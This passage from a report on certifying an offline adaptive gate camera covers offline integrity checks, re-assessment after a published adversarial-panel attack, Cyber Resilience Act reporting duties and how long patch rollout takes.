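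The two-year life is also a judgement. *Certificate validity* (2021), from the CCDB, the board that maintains Common Criteria, explains that a certificate is technically valid only when it is issued, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. The usual five-year life is administrative and determines how long the product stays on the public list. Two years suits a camera better, since attacks on image recognition develop quickly and the maker can't patch the camera remotely.

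### Checking a camera that nobody can connect to

Between issue and expiry, an installed camera may drift, or someone may poison it or tamper with it. The certification body can require five kinds of check, all of which work without a network:

| Measure | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reset to the signed state | The camera loses useful adaptation and refuses more listed vehicles until it has adapted again | The attacker prepares and attacks between two resets |
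| Self-test on stored reference inputs | Some storage, computing time and false alarms | The poisoned behaviour affects only vehicles outside the stored set |
| Sealed log, read at service visits | A technician's time and a tool for analysing the log | The technician finds the attack months after it succeeded |
| Time-limited authorisation | Someone has to bring a renewal to the site | A renewal arrives late and a needed device stops |
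| Re-testing of returned units | Replacement cameras, transport and laboratory time | The sample misses the one camera that an intruder poisoned |

**Scheduled resets** are simple, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will in most cases require a way to reset a product to its original state. In the invented results for the gate camera, a frozen copy refused 6 per cent of listed vehicles and an adapting copy refused 2 per cent. If 60 listed vehicles come each day and the camera readapts at a steady pace over two weeks, each reset causes about 17 extra refusals. That might be tolerable twice a year, but not weekly. Even a nightly reset would not stop an intruder who makes ten visits and the final attempt in one night. Resets also make it easier to poison the statistics if they restart a schedule that gives early images more weight. The maker also has to preserve the references that staff signed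 on site, or every reset will empty the list of vehicles.

A nightly **self-test** takes little time. A camera that needs 20 milliseconds per image can process 200 stored images in four seconds. The set should include images of the panels that the laboratory used, to detect whether adaptation has made one of them work. These images need encryption, because a thief could otherwise copy the designs. Stored images don't test the lens, so the maker might also fix a printed target opposite the camera for it to photograph each night.

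The site's staff need to see the result. Patel recommends a command that makes a product report whether it is in its certified configuration, and ranks this the most valuable of the study's proposed design changes. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years. On the gate camera, the command could report the software version, the largest distance any reference has moved and the result of the last self-test. The secure hardware should check the state and sign the report, because an attacker who controlled the ordinary software could make it display anything.

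**Sealed logs** give the best evidence of what happened, but only once a technician reads them. With a visit every six months, an attack at a random time goes unnoticed for three months on average. The technician also needs to know what to look for, because each poisoned update appears in the log as a confident match with a listed vehicle. The camera could save the image behind every update, which at 50 kilobytes each would take about 540 megabytes between visits. The technician could then look at the references that had changed most and check whether the images saved for the white pickup had gradually come to look like a lorry. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to record relevant internal activity but lets the user opt out, so the imagined certificate makes logging a condition of use.

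**Time-limited authorisation** lets the certification body influence cameras it cannot contact. The maker issues a signed file that names the unit, the software version and an end date, and the quarry's manager loads it from a memory card. If someone discovers a serious flaw, the certification body can tell the maker to stop renewing that version. If 90-day authorisations expire on evenly spread dates, cameras would keep theirs for another 45 days on average. The camera should also count its hours of operation, so an intruder can't extend the period by turning back the clock.

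The authorisation may run out while people still depend on the device, for example because snow blocks the road to the quarry or the maker goes out of business. If the barrier then stays shut, the staff will prop it open. For a ventilator or a flood pump, a sudden stop could be worse than any attack the expiry was meant to prevent. The maker should therefore let the device lose functions in stages, and a device that keeps someone alive should never stop because its authorisation has expired. The gate camera could warn the staff for 30 days, then stop adapting and return to its signed state. After a further month, it could require a key for every opening.

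**Re-testing returned units** shows how adaptation has gone at real sites. The laboratory swaps some installed cameras for new ones and repeats its attacks on the old ones in their adapted states. If it finds no weak state in 59 randomly chosen cameras, it can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5 per cent of the installed cameras are weak in that way. This works for a weakness that develops at many sites, such as references that spread out in dusty places, but is likely to miss a targeted attack. If an intruder has poisoned one camera out of 400, a sample of 20 has a 5 per cent chance of including it. The sample must be random because owners who choose which cameras to return will send back the ones that give them trouble.

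Nightly self-tests, half-yearly log checks and 90-day authorisations are a sensible minimum for the gate camera. A reset is most useful when a log or self-test looks suspicious. Re-testing can be made cheaper if technicians copy the sealed states at service visits and the laboratory loads the copies into a test camera, but this would miss any tampering with the hardware.

### When someone publishes a new attack

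Suppose that researchers publish a printable panel that fools the gate camera's network. The camera hasn't changed, but its certificate now rests on an outdated search for attacks. Common Criteria has three procedures for keeping a certificate up to date, which CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes:

- **Maintenance** extends a certificate to a new version whose changes have little or no effect on security. The maker analyses the changes and the certification body reviews the analysis.
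- **Re-evaluation** covers changes with a major effect. A laboratory examines the new version, reusing earlier results where it can, and the product gets a new certificate.
- **Re-assessment** covers an unchanged product when attacks have changed. The original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis at the original level.

The new panel warrants re-assessment. CCDB warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since certification, so a recent maintenance report would not reassure a buyer who had read about the panel. In the re-assessment, the laboratory would also rescore its old attacks, since published designs may have made them easier.

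The international rules give the certificate holder, usually the maker, a good deal of control. The holder asks for the re-assessment and chooses whether to publish the report:

| Result | Holder publishes the report | Holder does not publish it |
|---|---|---|
| The product still reaches its certified level | The certificate's validity is extended | Nothing changes |
| The product no longer reaches it | The expiry date stays the same, and the level now reached becomes public | The certificate becomes invalid and moves to the archive |

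A buyer who checks only the expiry date could therefore miss a published failure. A maker who expects to fail might also never request a re-assessment. The EU treats a failed re-assessment more strictly. Under the European Commission's 2025 amendment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, and may issue a new one with a different scope. Japan's scheme, run by the agency IPA, accepts any number of re-assessment applications, but the maker must apply at least three months before the certificate expires. For an offline product, the certification body should reserve the right to start a re-assessment itself.

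Repairing the camera would leave it without a certificate until the laboratory had re-evaluated it. Patel writes that the owner of a certified product must either install each security patch and leave the certified version behind, or keep that version and its known flaw. The European Commission gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires re-evaluation.

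A maker can prepare for this by having the laboratory assess its process for producing patches. The certificate may then include that process, according to Lexaris's reprint of the EU scheme's rules. This is worth the extra work for an offline product, because technicians may visit only once or twice a year and shouldn't have to wait for paperwork. If the camera has no assessed process, the owner should still install the patch, because a certificate protects nobody if anyone can defeat the software with a printed panel.

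Adaptation within the certified limits needs none of these procedures, because the certificate already covers it. But if the maker responds to the new panel by reducing the reference limit from 0.5 to 0.2, that changes the certified object, and the laboratory would have to check that the new limit stops the attack and that listed vehicles still get in after a dusty month.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of the maker

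Certification under Common Criteria is usually voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on makers whether or not they seek a certificate. The Act can apply to offline products. According to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a summary of the text that Parliament adopted, it covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to "a device or network". The gate camera is probably covered, because it sends signals to the barrier's controller and connects to a technician's laptop. Products made exclusively for defence or national security are exempt.

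Under the Act (EUR-Lex), the maker must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people will use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. If a camera is expected to last 12 years, the maker can't stop support after five. The maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally provide security updates free of charge, and keep each update available for at least ten years. If a product does not meet the Act's requirements, the maker must correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

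The published panel would not by itself start the Act's reporting deadlines. These apply to an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used. Once the maker learns of one, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national incident response team and to ENISA, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

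The 24 hours start only when the maker learns of the break-in. The quarry's camera can't report that someone has used the panel, and the staff may not notice a theft for weeks. If the maker learns of the break-in only when a technician checks the log five months later, it could still meet every deadline, even if an intruder had used the same panel at ten other sites in the meantime. Makers of offline products should ask owners to report suspicious admissions and have technicians send in log findings on the day of the visit.

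The maker must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and what they can do about it. A connected product can display a warning, but the maker of the gate camera has to phone or write to each quarry, so it needs to know who owns each unit, including units that have changed owners. The certification body should ask for a register of owners and test it, for example by having the maker contact 20 randomly chosen sites within two days.

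The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary can use effectively under practical operational conditions, so a panel that works only in a laboratory might not count. The maker and the researchers may disagree about that, so the laboratory should try the panel at a real barrier. The answer also affects sales, because the Act forbids makers to put products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market.

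The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. An existing security certificate may not satisfy them. According to a press release from Advantech (2026) about a storage controller that passed an IEC 62443-4-2 assessment, such a result can support a conformity assessment under the Act but does not replace one.

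### How long it takes to reach every camera

The Act's 14-day deadline starts when a remedy exists, which for an offline product can be months before the remedy reaches the devices.

Suppose the maker of the gate camera has 400 units in the field and finishes a patch 30 days after the panel appears. Its technicians can visit five sites per working day, so they need 80 working days, or about 16 weeks. The last camera gets the patch around day 142.

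If the certification body has the maker stop renewing the old version on the day the panel appears, every 90-day authorisation will run out by day 90, when the technicians will have reached about 214 sites. The other 186 cameras will start to lose functions before anyone can repair them, which may cause more trouble at some quarries than the panel would. If the body allows renewals until every camera has its patch, some sites will be vulnerable for almost five months to anyone who can print the panel.

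The certification body can avoid both outcomes by allowing one renewal for sites that take a temporary precaution, such as a keypad code or a night guard. The technicians should first visit the sites with the most to lose, and the maker could post the patch on signed memory cards to quarries whose staff can install it. The body should do this calculation before it issues the certificate. If a maker needs five months to reach all its cameras, it should have to show in advance how owners will protect their sites for that long.
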